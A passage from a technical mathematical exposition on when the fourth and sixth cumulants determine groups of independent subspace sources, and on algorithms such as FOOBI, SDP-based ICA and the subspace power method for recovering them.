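Their proof adds terms one at a time. Let $a_m$ be the dimension of the overlap between the span of m generic tangent spaces and one further generic tangent space. It starts at zero and never decreases. Suppose $a_m$ is positive and adding another term doesn't change it. Then replacing any of the m terms leaves the overlap unchanged, so the overlap lies in the span for every generic choice of m terms. The intersection of all these spans is preserved by every change of basis, so it must be the whole space. Once $a_m$ is positive, it therefore rises by at least one with each new term until the tangent spaces span the whole space, which takes at most N steps. Spanning the space takes at least D/N terms, so $a_m$ can't become positive before m reaches D/N − N.

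Quartics in at most L variables satisfy these requirements, with the values of D and N above. Blomenhofer and Casarotti don't list this family among their applications, so the bounds for groups below are derived from their theorem. For planes in 768 dimensions, a generic tensor has finitely many decompositions for up to 9,503,363 groups, 1,537 fewer than the parameter count allows.

A theorem by Massarenti and Mella gives conditions under which a sum with finitely many decompositions has only one. In the form Blomenhofer and Casarotti use, a sum of R terms has a unique decomposition if R + 1 generic tangent spaces are independent and a general tangent space belongs to only finitely many members of the family, up to scale. Quartics in L variables meet the second condition, as the following steps show.

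1. The tangent space determines the subspace. Its elements have degree at most one in variables outside the group, so it contains the fourth power of a linear form only if that form uses the group's variables alone.
2. Given the subspace, the tangent space also determines the span of the L partial derivatives of $q_g$.
3. If another quartic has the same span of derivatives, its derivatives are linear combinations of those of $q_g$. Mixed second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation, and the second derivatives of a general quartic are linearly independent. Together these facts force the new quartic to be a multiple of $q_g$.

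The exact fourth cumulant of generic groups therefore determines all subspaces and cores when R ≤ D/N − N − 1. The theorems concern complex tensors, but a real decomposition that is unique among complex decompositions is also unique among real ones.

This bound is close to the parameter count in high dimensions but useless in low ones. For planes in ten dimensions, it gives 12 groups, while the parameter count allows 34. In eight dimensions or fewer, it gives at most one group.

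Circle groups need separate treatment, because "generic" here refers to all quartic cores. The core of a signal that lies on a circle or an ellipse is a multiple of $(w^\top S w)^2$ for some matrix S, and almost no quartic has this form. But the squares of quadratic forms of rank at most L are also an invariant family, of dimension L(d − L) + L(L+1)/2. The same theorems then show that up to 9,515,748 generic ellipses in 768 dimensions have no other decomposition into ellipses, though they don't exclude a decomposition into different planes with cores of another shape.

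Groups of different sizes are harder to handle. The argument about overlaps also works when the last term comes from a second family, so one can add a single five-dimensional group to as many as 9,501,015 generic planes in 768 dimensions, and the tangent spaces stay independent. *On defectivity of joins, reducible secants and Fröberg's conjecture* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2025) extends the method to sums with many terms from each of several families. One application shows that suitable moments of a mixture of Gaussian and Laplace distributions leave only finitely many possible parameters. The paper treats the families as separate components of one set, which doesn't directly fit groups of two and five dimensions, because every quartic in two variables is also a quartic in at most five.

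### The rank of the quadricovariance

Many algorithms start by flattening the fourth cumulant into the d² × d² quadricovariance. The columns that group g contributes to this matrix, reshaped as d × d matrices, have the form $A_g M A_g^\top$ with M a symmetric L × L matrix. These matrices form a space of dimension L(L+1)/2, and all symmetric d × d matrices form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2. The groups can therefore contribute independent pieces to the quadricovariance only if

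$$R\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2} \le \frac{d(d+1)}{2}.$$

Whether generic groups contribute independent pieces depends on the quadrics that contain their subspaces, where a quadric is the zero set of a quadratic form $v^\top Q v$. A symmetric matrix $Q$ is orthogonal to every matrix $A_g M A_g^\top$ (the sum of products of matching entries is zero) exactly when $v^\top Q v = 0$ for every $v$ in group $g$'s subspace. The dimension that the groups leave unused is therefore the number of linearly independent quadrics that contain all the subspaces.

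Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2009), in *Subspace arrangements, configurations of linear spaces and the quadrics containing them*, determined this number for generic subspaces. When 2L ≤ d it is

$$\max\left(\frac{d(d+1)}{2} - R\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2},\ 0\right),$$

so the pieces are independent until they fill the space. If 2L exceeds d, any two of the subspaces intersect, and Carlini and colleagues give a corrected formula. The rank of the quadricovariance reaches R·L(L+1)/2 when the cores have full rank, meaning that each group contributes all L(L+1)/2 dimensions. The core of a circle has full rank. The core $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ contributes only two dimensions instead of three.

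| d | L | Parameter count | Generic uniqueness | Rank of the quadricovariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 34 | 12 | 18 |
| 768 | 1 | 19,022,176 | 19,021,407 | 295,296 |
| 768 | 2 | 9,504,900 | 9,503,362 | 98,432 |
| 768 | 5 | 3,760,368 | 3,756,482 | 19,686 |

The entries are numbers of groups. No method can recover more generic groups than the parameter count allows. The next column gives the sufficient condition derived above, which for L = 1 guarantees 769 fewer groups than the known theorem for single directions. The last column limits only methods that rely on the column space of the quadricovariance. For planes in 768 dimensions, the tensor determines almost a hundred times as many groups as those methods can handle.

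### A test with quadrics

The column space (range) of the quadricovariance gives a test for single vectors that doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. A vector $v$ passes if the matrix $vv^\top$ lies in the range. If the cores have full rank and the pieces are independent, every vector in a group's subspace passes. Since the range consists of all symmetric matrices orthogonal to the matrices $Q$ above, $v$ passes exactly when it lies on every quadric that contains all the subspaces.

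When L = 1, this test is the catalecticant method that Laface and colleagues describe. For generic columns, only the sources pass it as long as R ≤ d(d−1)/2, the threshold of Wang and Seigal. No such guarantee holds for subspaces of higher dimension, and two small cases show how it fails.

Each quadric lowers the dimension of the solution set by at most one, so the test needs at least d − L quadrics to isolate subspaces of dimension L. For planes in 768 dimensions, this requirement reduces the limit from 98,432 groups to 98,176. Above that number, some vectors outside every group pass the test, at least if complex vectors are included.

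### Three planes in four dimensions

Take again the planes (a, b, 0, 0), (0, 0, a, b) and (a, b, a, b). The formula gives 10 − 9 = 1 quadric, and it is

$$x_1x_4 - x_2x_3 = 0.$$

One equation can't separate three planes from the rest of a four-dimensional space. For example, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) satisfies the equation but lies in none of the three planes. *Castelnuovo-Mumford regularity and arithmetic Cohen-Macaulayness of complete bipartite subspace arrangements* (2012) gives the general fact in projective language, where planes through the origin become lines. Three lines, no two of which meet, lie on a unique smooth quadric surface, and all three belong to one of the two families of lines that sweep it out. Here the two families are the planes (αa, αb, βa, βb) and the planes (αa, βa, αb, βb), with a fixed ratio α : β for each plane. Every vector in these planes satisfies the equation.

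This doesn't yet prove that the tensor leaves the planes undetermined, since a rival set must also reproduce the cores. The three circles of the running example do have rivals. Let p = (t₁, t₂) and q = (t₃, t₄). Expanding both sides verifies the identity

$$|p|^4 + |q|^4 + |p+q|^4 = \tfrac19\left(|p-q|^4 + |p+2q|^4 + |2p+q|^4\right).$$

The left side, times −3/8, is the fourth cumulant of unit circles in the three planes. The right side, times the same factor, is the fourth cumulant of circles of radius $1/\sqrt3$ in the planes (a, b, −a, −b), (a, b, 2a, 2b) and (2a, 2b, a, b). The covariances agree as well, because

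$$|p|^2 + |q|^2 + |p+q|^2 = \tfrac13\left(|p-q|^2 + |p+2q|^2 + |2p+q|^2\right).$$

The odd cumulants of a circle are zero, so these two models agree in every cumulant up to order five. They belong to a continuous family, for the same reason that a planar core splits into three fourth powers in infinitely many ways. An algorithm that fits the fourth cumulant perfectly can therefore return three wrong planes.

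Other cores in the same planes remove the ambiguity. Suppose the signals lie on ellipses with the matrices $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ from the previous section, for which three covariance conditions determined the planes. The quadricovariance has rank nine and each plane adds at most three to the rank, so every plane of a rival set must lie entirely on the quadric surface and therefore belong to one of the two families.

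A plane (αa, αb, βa, βb) with core c contributes the quartic c(αp + βq). Each of its coefficients is the product of one number from the list $(\alpha^4, \alpha^3\beta, \alpha^2\beta^2, \alpha\beta^3, \beta^4)$ and one of the five coefficients of c. The tensor therefore corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix that is the sum of three outer products. The coefficient lists of the three cores are linearly independent, so this matrix has rank three, and its columns span the same space as the three lists of powers. Lists of powers for up to five different ratios α : β are linearly independent, so no fourth plane of the same family fits. A plane of the other family would fit only if some combination of the three cores were a single fourth power, and solving for the coefficients shows that none is. The fourth cumulant therefore determines these three planes, even though the quadric test can't find them.

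Generic planes with circles behave like the ellipses, because a change of basis that brings three generic planes into the standard position also stretches the circles, generally by different amounts. The running example is ambiguous because its three cores are identical in matching coordinates.

### Three planes in five dimensions

With one more dimension there are 15 − 9 = 6 quadrics, more than the three that the equation count requires. After a change of basis, any three generic planes take the form

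$$(a, b, 0, 0, 0), \qquad (0, 0, a, b, 0), \qquad (b, 0, b, 0, a).$$

The quadrics that contain them all are combinations of

$$x_1x_4,\quad x_2x_3,\quad x_2x_4,\quad x_2x_5,\quad x_4x_5,\quad (x_1 - x_3)x_5 .$$

If $x_5$ isn't zero, then $x_2 = x_4 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_3$, which gives the third plane. If $x_5$ is zero, the remaining equations give the first two planes and a fourth, made up of the vectors $(a, 0, b, 0, 0)$. All vectors in this fourth plane pass the test, even though it doesn't correspond to any source.

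The fourth plane shares a line with each of the other three, along (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). It passes because a quadratic form that is zero on three different lines in a plane is zero on the whole plane. A procedure that collected passing vectors and grouped them into planes would report four groups.

In this case the tensor alone is enough to detect the error. Any three planes that fit it must together produce its nine-dimensional range. Only the first plane contains vectors with a nonzero $x_2$, only the second has a nonzero $x_4$, and only the third has a nonzero $x_5$, so the extra plane can't replace any of them. The fourth cumulant therefore determines the three planes if their cores have full rank. But a fit that allows four groups has many solutions, because part of the signal along each shared line can be assigned to the extra plane.

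A plane that meets each of three generic planes in a line exists only in five dimensions or fewer. Specifying a plane in d dimensions takes 2(d − 2) parameters, and requiring it to meet a given plane in a line imposes d − 3 conditions. Three such requirements can be met only if 3(d − 3) ≤ 2(d − 2), or d ≤ 5. In higher dimensions, more groups might still admit extra vectors through more complicated coincidences. Carlini and colleagues count the quadrics but don't determine their common zeros, so for L ≥ 2 their count doesn't prove that only the groups pass.

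### Cubics and the sixth cumulant

The sixth cumulant gives a stronger test, which uses cubic forms instead of quadratic ones. A vector v passes if v ⊗ v ⊗ v lies in the range of the cumulant flattened into a d³ × d³ matrix. If the sixth-order cores have full rank and the pieces are independent, v passes exactly when every cubic form that vanishes on all the subspaces also vanishes at v.

For the three planes in four dimensions, these cubics include the products of $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$ with any coordinate, so a passing vector still lies on the quadric surface and has the form (αa, αb, βa, βb). They also include

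$$x_1x_3(x_1 - x_3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2x_4(x_2 - x_4).$$

Each of these is zero on all three planes, and on the surface they equal αβ(α − β)a³ and αβ(α − β)b³. Since a and b can't both be zero for a nonzero vector, a passing vector must have α = 0, β = 0 or α = β. These conditions give the three original planes, so nothing else passes. In five dimensions, $x_1x_3(x_1 - x_3)$ also vanishes on all three groups, and it removes the spurious plane, where it equals ab(a − b).

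The core of a unit circle has full rank at order six, so the sixth cumulant of x determines the planes in the running example. Along the first coordinate axis, for example, this cumulant is 2.5 for the original circles and about 3.06 for the rival planes above.

For planes, the rank of this larger matrix follows from a theorem of Hartshorne and Hirschowitz on generic lines in projective space, which Carlini and colleagues cite. The theorem implies that generic planes in four or more dimensions contribute independent pieces at every order until they fill the space. A plane contributes four dimensions at order six, and cubic forms in 768 variables have 75,792,640 coefficients, so the rank determines the number of groups up to 18,948,160 planes. This is about twice the number that parameter counting allows for the fourth cumulant, but the matrix has 453 million rows. The theorem establishes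 only the rank, and the argument that no extra vector passes covers only the two small examples.

### What the whole distribution determines

The subtraction argument uses the whole distribution and doesn't limit the number of groups. It shows that if $s_1$ is not Gaussian and the subspace of $A_1$ meets the other subspaces in its model only at zero, then any second model with the same distribution contains a subspace that shares at least a line with the subspace of $A_1$.

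The proof assumes there is no such subspace and removes the terms of all the other subspaces one at a time. Removing the term of a subspace U requires a shift h perpendicular to U with $A_1^\top h = \delta$, for any vector δ of L numbers. Such a shift always exists, because otherwise a nonzero c would satisfy $c \cdot A_1^\top h = 0$ for all h perpendicular to U. Then $A_1c$ would lie in U, although U and the column space of $A_1$ share only zero. Let $\psi_1$ be the log characteristic function of $s_1$, evaluated at $w = A_1^\top u$. Each shift and subtraction turns it into a difference, starting with $\psi_1(w + \delta) - \psi_1(w)$. Once the other terms are gone, the repeated difference is zero for all small δ, so $\psi_1$ is a polynomial and $s_1$ is Gaussian. Gaussian noise doesn't affect the argument, since it only adds a quadratic polynomial.

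For L = 2, this leaves open whether a rival plane can share only one line with the original. It can, even when no group splits into independent parts. Put the signal $(e_1 + e_3,\ e_2 + e_3)$ in each of the three planes of the running example, with nine independent random signs in total. Then

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} e_{11} + e_{13} + e_{31} + e_{33} \\ e_{12} + e_{13} + e_{32} + e_{33} \\ e_{21} + e_{23} + e_{31} + e_{33} \\ e_{22} + e_{23} + e_{32} + e_{33} \end{pmatrix},$$

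where the first index gives the plane. Now collect the terms by the second index instead. The three signs $e_{11}, e_{21}, e_{31}$ contribute a vector in the plane (a, 0, b, 0), the next three a vector in (0, a, 0, b), and the last three a vector in (a, a, b, b). The same random vector is therefore a sum of three independent planar groups in two different ways. In both, the planes meet only at zero. No group splits, because each contains three independent non-Gaussian signs along three different directions of its plane. All four conditions for a unique answer from the earlier section hold, and no amount of data can decide between the two sets of planes.

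For planes, the subtraction argument also shows which signals permit such a rival. Assume that the planes in the second model also meet one another only at zero, and that none of them equals the plane of $A_1$. If one of them shares the line through $A_1c_k$, the available shifts satisfy $\delta \cdot c_k = 0$, and the subtractions leave

$$\psi_1(w) = \text{polynomial} + \sum_k f_k(c_k \cdot w)$$

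for some functions $f_k$ of a single number. The sums of signs have exactly this form. A rotationally symmetric signal can't have it unless it is Gaussian. Rotating w leaves $\psi_1$ unchanged but turns all the directions $c_k$, and comparing the two expressions by the same subtractions shows that every $f_k$ is a polynomial.

Any second model must therefore contain the plane of every circle group, whether the circle is always on or switches on and off. The same holds for ellipses, because a change of basis within the plane turns them into circles. If R circles lie in planes that meet only at zero, their exact distribution determines all R planes among models of this kind, however large R is. This is true even of the three circles in four dimensions, even though other sets of planes give the same cumulants up to order five.

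## Computing the decomposition from cumulants

Finding the subspaces is a separate problem from proving that they are unique. Hillar and Lim proved that decomposing tensors is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that handles every tensor. *Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA* (Kileel and Pereira, 2019) cites that result and a conjecture that, for random tensors, efficient algorithms succeed up to a rank on the order of the square root of the number of entries and fail at ranks much above it. For a fourth-order tensor this square root is d², while the number of directions the tensor determines grows as d³. With 768 sensors, the methods below can recover at most a few hundred thousand single sources, although the exact tensor determines 19 million.

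### FOOBI, step by step

Start with single sources (L = 1) whose fourth cumulants $\lambda_g$ are all positive, and write $E_g = a_g a_g^\top$. The quadricovariance is then

$$C = \sum_{g=1}^{R} \lambda_g\, \mathrm{vec}(E_g)\,\mathrm{vec}(E_g)^\top,$$

where vec lists the d² entries of a matrix in one column. FOOBI, short for fourth-order-only blind identification, is the algorithm that De Lathauwer and colleagues published in 2007. Comon and De Lathauwer's chapter in Comon and Jutten sets out its steps.

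1. Compute the eigenvectors of C with nonzero eigenvalues. If the matrices $E_g$ are linearly independent, there are exactly R of them. Multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue and reshape it into a symmetric d × d matrix. Call the results $F_1, \dots, F_R$.
2. For every pair, compute the four-index array $\Gamma(F_r, F_s)$, where
$$\Gamma(X,Y)_{ijkl} = X_{ij}Y_{kl} + Y_{ij}X_{kl} - X_{ik}Y_{jl} - Y_{ik}X_{jl}.$$
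3. Find all symmetric R × R matrices M that satisfy the linear equations $\sum_{r,s} M_{rs}\,\Gamma(F_r,F_s) = 0$.
4. Find the orthogonal matrix V that diagonalizes all these solutions at once.
5. Compute $\sum_r V_{rg}F_r$ for each g. This matrix equals $\sqrt{\lambda_g}\,E_g$, and its leading eigenvector is $a_g$ up to scale.

The eigenvectors alone don't give the sources, because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular and the vectors $\mathrm{vec}(E_g)$ usually aren't. But the $F_r$ and the $\sqrt{\lambda_g}E_g$ are both square roots of C, so an orthogonal matrix V connects them: $F_r = \sum_g V_{rg}\sqrt{\lambda_g}\,E_g$. The map Γ identifies V. The entries of $\Gamma(X,X)$ are twice the 2 × 2 minors of X, so $\Gamma(X,X)$ is zero exactly when X has rank one or less. Substituting the expression for $F_r$ into the equations of step 3 therefore removes every term with $\Gamma(E_g,E_g)$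 and leaves only pairs of different sources. If the arrays $\Gamma(E_g,E_h)$ with g < h are linearly independent, each pair's coefficient must be zero, so $V^\top M V$ is diagonal. The linear test of Wang and Seigal checks the same independence, so FOOBI can recover any matrix A that passes the test, given exact cumulants.

Two sources are enough to follow the calculation by hand. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be unit vectors with inner product c, neither parallel nor perpendicular, and let both fourth cumulants be 1. The nonzero eigenvalues of C are $1 + c^2$ and $1 - c^2$, and step 1 gives

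$$F_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(E_1 + E_2), \qquad F_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(E_1 - E_2).$$

Neither $F_1$ nor $F_2$ has rank one. Since $\Gamma(F_1,F_1) = \Gamma(E_1,E_2)$, $\Gamma(F_2,F_2) = -\Gamma(E_1,E_2)$ and $\Gamma(F_1,F_2) = 0$, the equations reduce to $M_{11} = M_{22}$ with $M_{12}$ free. All such matrices have the eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Combining $F_1$ and $F_2$ with the entries of each eigenvector as weights gives $E_1$ and $E_2$.

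### How many sources FOOBI can handle

A symmetric d × d matrix has $d^2(d^2-1)/12$ linearly independent 2 × 2 minors. The R(R−1)/2 arrays $\Gamma(E_g,E_h)$ can't be independent if there are more of them than this, which gives

$$R(R-1) \le \frac{d^2(d^2-1)}{6}.$$

Comon and De Lathauwer write the limit for real data in a longer form that simplifies to this one. They conjecture that generic columns reach the limit, and they give an algorithm that can check this for any given d. For two to eight sensors the limit is 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20 and 26 sources, and for large d it is about 0.41 d². With 768 sensors it is 240,794.

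FOOBI-2, a variant from the same paper, detects rank one with $XY + YX - \mathrm{tr}(X)Y - \mathrm{tr}(Y)X$. Setting Y = X gives $2X(X - \mathrm{tr}(X)I)$, which vanishes only if X has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. The algorithm then searches for an orthogonal V that makes the diagonals of d(d+1)/2 matrices zero. For real data it allows up to d(d+1)/2 sources, as long as the decomposition is unique. Its drawback is that the search for V is iterative, whereas on exact data FOOBI needs only linear equations and an ordinary eigenvalue decomposition.

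Both variants assume that the fourth cumulants share a sign. If all are negative, one can process −C. With mixed signs, FOOBI still works, but V is a general invertible matrix, so step 4 needs a harder kind of joint diagonalization. Comon and De Lathauwer also apply the same steps to covariance matrices from K conditions or time delays, under the name SOBIUM, where V isn't orthogonal either.

### The 2007 simulations

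De Lathauwer and colleagues tested the algorithms on complex-valued radio signals. In the main experiment, four antennas received signals from five or six sources, each taking four equally likely values, with Gaussian noise added. Over 100 runs with 5,000 samples, FOOBI and FOOBI-2 were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than BIRTH, the sixth-order method of the BIOME family. BIRTH also took about 40 times as long, because estimating the sixth-order cumulant took more than 90% of its running time. AC-DC, a general algorithm for joint diagonalization, used the same fourth-order statistics as FOOBI and FOOBI-2 but failed to estimate the mixture reliably.

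BIRTH did better when two columns nearly coincided. As a sixth-order method, it separates the cubes of the columns, which lie further apart than the squares $a_g a_g^\top$ that fourth-order methods separate. Two unit columns with inner product 0.95 have squares with inner product 0.90 and cubes with inner product 0.86.

Another experiment had three sensors and five sources, one more than FOOBI can handle with complex signals. FOOBI-2 still worked and was again more accurate than BIRTH. The largest test had 25 sources and 18 sensors, but it started from the exact cumulant, added noise directly to its entries, and redrew any badly conditioned mixing matrix. It therefore measures how well the algebra tolerates errors, but not how many samples are needed to make them that small. It was also far from the theoretical limit of 216 complex sources for 18 sensors.

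### Covariances of reweighted samples

FOOBI's linear system needs memory on the order of $d^4R^2$ numbers. For 49 sensors and 150 sources this is already about a terabyte. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, avoid both the system and the fourth cumulant. They choose a vector t, weight each sample by $e^{t\cdot x}$, and compute the covariance matrix of the weighted data. This matrix is the second derivative of the cumulant generating function at t, so for independent sources it has the form

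$$\nabla^2 K_x(t) = \sum_{g=1}^{R} \omega_g(t)\, a_g a_g^\top .$$

Each choice of t gives different weights $\omega_g(t)$, so one data set can serve as many artificial conditions. The matrices from more than R of these conditions generally span the same space as $E_1, \dots, E_R$. Gaussian noise would add the same matrix for every t, so subtracting the ordinary covariance matrix would remove it.

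Podosinnikova and colleagues find a column by choosing a matrix G and maximizing the sum of products of matching entries of G and B over all positive semidefinite B in the span with trace one. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers. The matrices $E_g$ (with unit columns) are corners of the feasible set, so the maximum often lies at one of them, and G determines which one. Repeating the search with random choices of G and clustering the solutions gives most columns. The algorithm then excludes those from the span and searches for the rest, although an error in an early column can cause errors in later ones.

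Their theorem assumes random unit columns and $G = uu^\top$ for a random unit vector u. If $R < (2-\varepsilon)\,d\log d$, then with probability approaching one as d grows, the program returns the column most closely aligned with u. Their simulations with 10 to 50 sensors suggest a much higher limit of d²/4. They showed that this limit is closely tied to the problem of fitting an ellipsoid through random points. Other researchers had conjectured the same number for that problem, which was still open at the time.

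With ten sensors and an exact span, the method matched or beat FOOBI up to about 25 sources and deteriorated beyond that, as expected from d²/4. With 15 sensors, 30 uniformly distributed sources and up to 210,000 samples, it was slightly more accurate than FOOBI. On 6.76 million 7 × 7 pixel patches from CIFAR-10, it fitted 150 columns in about two hours on a laptop. The resulting patterns were localized, as hoped, but there are no true columns to compare them with.

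### The subspace power method

Kileel and Pereira keep the quadricovariance but replace the linear system with a search for one column at a time. They compute the range of C and then maximize, over unit vectors v, the squared length of the projection of $v \otimes v$ onto it. This squared length is at most one, with equality exactly when $vv^\top$ lies in the range. For generic columns and R ≤ d(d−1)/2, only the sources' columns satisfy this condition. They maximize with a form of power method, similar to the repeated multiplication that finds a leading eigenvector. After finding a column, the algorithm solves for its weight, subtracts the term and starts again.

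Kileel and Pereira prove that the iteration always converges, and that for almost every starting point the limit satisfies the second-order conditions for a maximum. If the iteration starts close enough to a true column, it converges to that column. They don't rule out false local maxima, but in their simulations the iteration always reached a true column without restarts. On exact data, a false maximum would be easy to recognize because the projection would have length less than one. The method was about ten times as fast as the best existing algorithms and about equally robust to noise. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (2025) covers tensors with less symmetry, including stacked covariance matrices.

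All these methods rely on second powers of the columns. For two sensors, Comon and De Lathauwer's chapter describes a method that doesn't. The derivative of $\psi_g(a_g \cdot u)$ in the direction perpendicular to $a_g$ is zero, so applying one such derivative for each source to the log characteristic function of x gives zero. In two dimensions, the product of these derivatives is a combination of the R + 1 partial derivatives of order R, with coefficients that don't depend on u. Estimating the partial derivatives at several points gives linear equations for the coefficients, and the roots of the corresponding polynomial give the directions of the $a_g$. This makes the earlier subtraction argument constructive. The method sets no limit on R, but ten sources need derivatives of order ten.

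### From directions to groups

When the groups are planes, each contributes three dimensions to the range of the quadricovariance, and FOOBI's equations have more solutions than for single sources. A symmetric matrix $M$ solves them exactly when the tensor $\sum_{r,s} M_{rs}\,F_r \otimes F_s$ is unchanged by every reordering of its four indices. For single sources, these tensors are weighted sums of the fourth powers of the columns, with one free weight per source. Each plane instead contributes all quartics in its two variables, which have five free coefficients.

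If there are no further solutions, one change of basis brings all of them into blocks of size three, one block for each plane. The next section turns to finding such a basis when the number and sizes of the blocks are unknown. Counting equations gives the condition

$$9R^2 - 7R \le \frac{d^2(d^2-1)}{6},$$

or at most 80,265 planes in 768 dimensions. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Three planes in five dimensions satisfy it, yet the extra plane from the previous section adds two solutions to the expected fifteen, and these tie the blocks together.

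Kileel and Pereira also have a version of the power method for blocks, which to their knowledge was the first algorithm designed for the symmetric block term decomposition. It maximizes the same quantity, which now equals one on every vector of every group, so the search can end anywhere in a plane. Once the search has found a vector v, linear algebra can give the rest of the plane, because $vw^\top + wv^\top$ lies in the range for every w in the same group and, barring coincidences, for no other w.

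The maximum of this quantity picks out the same vectors as the quadric test, so it has the same blind spots. With three planes in five dimensions, some starting points lead to the extra plane (a, 0, b, 0, 0). Subtracting a term there can look perfectly legitimate. If the three cores are positive definite as matrices, there is a quartic

$$c_1 t_1^4 + c_2 t_3^4 + c_3 (t_1 + t_3)^4$$

in the variables of the extra plane whose removal lowers the rank of the quadricovariance from nine to six, just as removing a true group would. The quartic takes one piece from each of the three real groups, and what remains of each core has rank two instead of three. An algorithm that removes groups one at a time would get no warning from the rank. It is safer to collect planes from many starting points and then check which set of three reproduces the whole tensor.

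Kileel and Pereira apply their block algorithm to union-of-subspaces data. The fourth moment of such data is a sum of quartics, one for each subspace, like the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent groups. In their simulations, the algorithm was competitive with other methods for that problem. A sum of groups has an additional source of error, because estimating a fourth cumulant requires subtracting products of covariances from a fourth moment.

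### Gaussian groups that switch on and off

The block methods described so far allow any core. If the signals are rotationally symmetric within their planes, the cores are squares of quadratic forms, and one can use this extra structure. The simplest case is a group that is zero with probability $1 - p_g$ and otherwise a standard Gaussian vector in $L$ dimensions. $A_g$ can absorb any other covariance.

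When the group is on, its contribution to t · x is Gaussian with variance

$$h_g(t) = t^\top A_g A_g^\top t .$$

The cumulant generating function of this contribution is therefore

$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{h/2}\right) = \frac{p}{2}h + \frac{p(1-p)}{8}h^2 + \frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)}{48}h^3 + \dots,$$

leaving out the index g. Multiplying the last two terms by 4! and 6! gives the cumulants, and adding over groups gives

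$$\kappa_4(t \cdot x) = 3\sum_g p_g(1-p_g)\,h_g^2, \qquad \kappa_6(t \cdot x) = 15\sum_g p_g(1-p_g)(1-2p_g)\,h_g^3 .$$

The squares and the cubes have different weights. To make the weights equal, rescale the forms to $k_g = (1-2p_g)\,h_g$ and set

$$\lambda_g = \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{(1-2p_g)^2}.$$

Then $\kappa_4/3 = \sum_g \lambda_g k_g^2$ and $\kappa_6/15 = \sum_g \lambda_g k_g^3$. Finding the forms $k_g$ and weights $\lambda_g$ from two such sums is the problem that Taveira Blomenhofer (2023), in *Unique Powers-of-Forms Decompositions from Simple Gram Spectrahedra*, calls powers-of-forms decomposition.

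A solution gives both the subspaces and how often each group is active. Since $p_g(1-p_g) = \lambda_g/(1+4\lambda_g)$, the weight $\lambda_g$ narrows the probability that the group is active to two values, $p_g$ and $1-p_g$, and the sign of $k_g$ determines which is correct. The rescaling fails at $p_g = 1/2$, because the group then contributes nothing to the sixth cumulant.

Circles also fit this template, with a different scale factor. For a circle that is on with probability p < 1/2, the earlier formulas for its fourth and sixth cumulants give $k = \frac{1-9p+12p^2}{6(1-2p)}\,h$ and a positive weight, except at p ≈ 0.136, where the sixth cumulant vanishes. The weight is negative when p > 1/2, but Taveira Blomenhofer's theorem requires positive weights.

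### Recovering the quadratic forms

Let $f_2 = \sum_g \lambda_g k_g^2$ and $f_3 = \sum_g \lambda_g k_g^3$. If we knew the $R$-dimensional space spanned by the $k_g$, we could easily recover the $k_g$ themselves. We would choose a basis $u_1, \dots, u_R$ of this space and write $f_2$ and $f_3$ as polynomials of degree two and three in the $u_i$. These polynomials are unique if the products of three basis forms are linearly independent. Each $k_g$ is then a linear form in $R$ variables, and since the $k_g$ are linearly independent, an eigenvalue decomposition recovers them from $f_2$ and $f_3$.

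Finding the space is harder. Taveira Blomenhofer uses all quadratic forms q for which $f_2 - \varepsilon q^2$ is a sum of squares for some ε > 0. These forms make up a linear space that contains every $k_g$, and a semidefinite program can compute this space. Let N be its dimension. If the products of three forms from this space span a space of the largest possible dimension, $\binom{N+2}{3}$, then $f_2$ and $f_3$ have at most one decomposition with positive weights and linearly independent forms, and the algorithm finds this decomposition if it exists.

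This gives a certificate for a specific tensor, which the generic theorems of the previous section can't do. The certificate depends only on $f_2$, so one can check it before looking for the decomposition. It doesn't assume that the groups are typical, although a numerical solver can only confirm it up to rounding error.

Forms that come from planes fail the certificate at once. For a single plane,

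$$(t_1^2+t_2^2)^2 = (t_1^2-t_2^2)^2 + (2t_1t_2)^2,$$

so the space contains $t_1^2 + t_2^2$, $t_1^2 - t_2^2$ and $t_1t_2$. The identity is itself a relation between their products, and the dimension count falls short. Taveira Blomenhofer's remedy is to subtract the same quadratic form z from every $k_g$. For example, the square of $t_1^2 + t_2^2 - t_3^2$ has only one representation as a sum of squares, because every summand must vanish on the cone $t_1^2 + t_2^2 = t_3^2$ and is therefore a multiple of this form.

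Computing the shifted sums requires two more quantities:

$$\sum_g \lambda_g (k_g - z)^2 = f_2 - 2z f_1 + z^2 f_0, \qquad f_1 = \sum_g \lambda_g k_g, \qquad f_0 = \sum_g \lambda_g .$$

In Taveira Blomenhofer's setting, where each sample comes from one of several Gaussians, $f_0$ is one and the second moments give $f_1$. In the sum model neither is available exactly. The covariance gives $\sum_g p_g h_g$, but $f_1$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by $(1-p_g)/(1-2p_g)$. This factor is 1.010 at p = 0.01 and 1.056 at p = 0.05, so the covariance is a fair approximation to $f_1$ when groups are rarely active. If all groups have the same p, the factor is a single unknown number. But Gaussian noise also contributes to the covariance, and $f_0$ has to be guessed or searched for. The guarantees for the shifted problem therefore don't carry over to sums of groups unless $f_0$ and $f_1$ are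 known some other way.

### What is proven, and what the experiments suggest

Taveira Blomenhofer proves that up to d − 1 subspaces of dimension L can be recovered from the exact moments of data from their union, for an open set of parameters. This set has positive probability but may be small. The proof builds it around forms $t_i^2 + t_d^2$, which correspond to planes that all contain the last coordinate axis, so the guarantee covers planes that nearly share a line. With d = 768, the limit is 767 subspaces for any L. This is one more than De Lathauwer's covariance condition allows for planes, and about four times as many as it allows for eight-dimensional subspaces.

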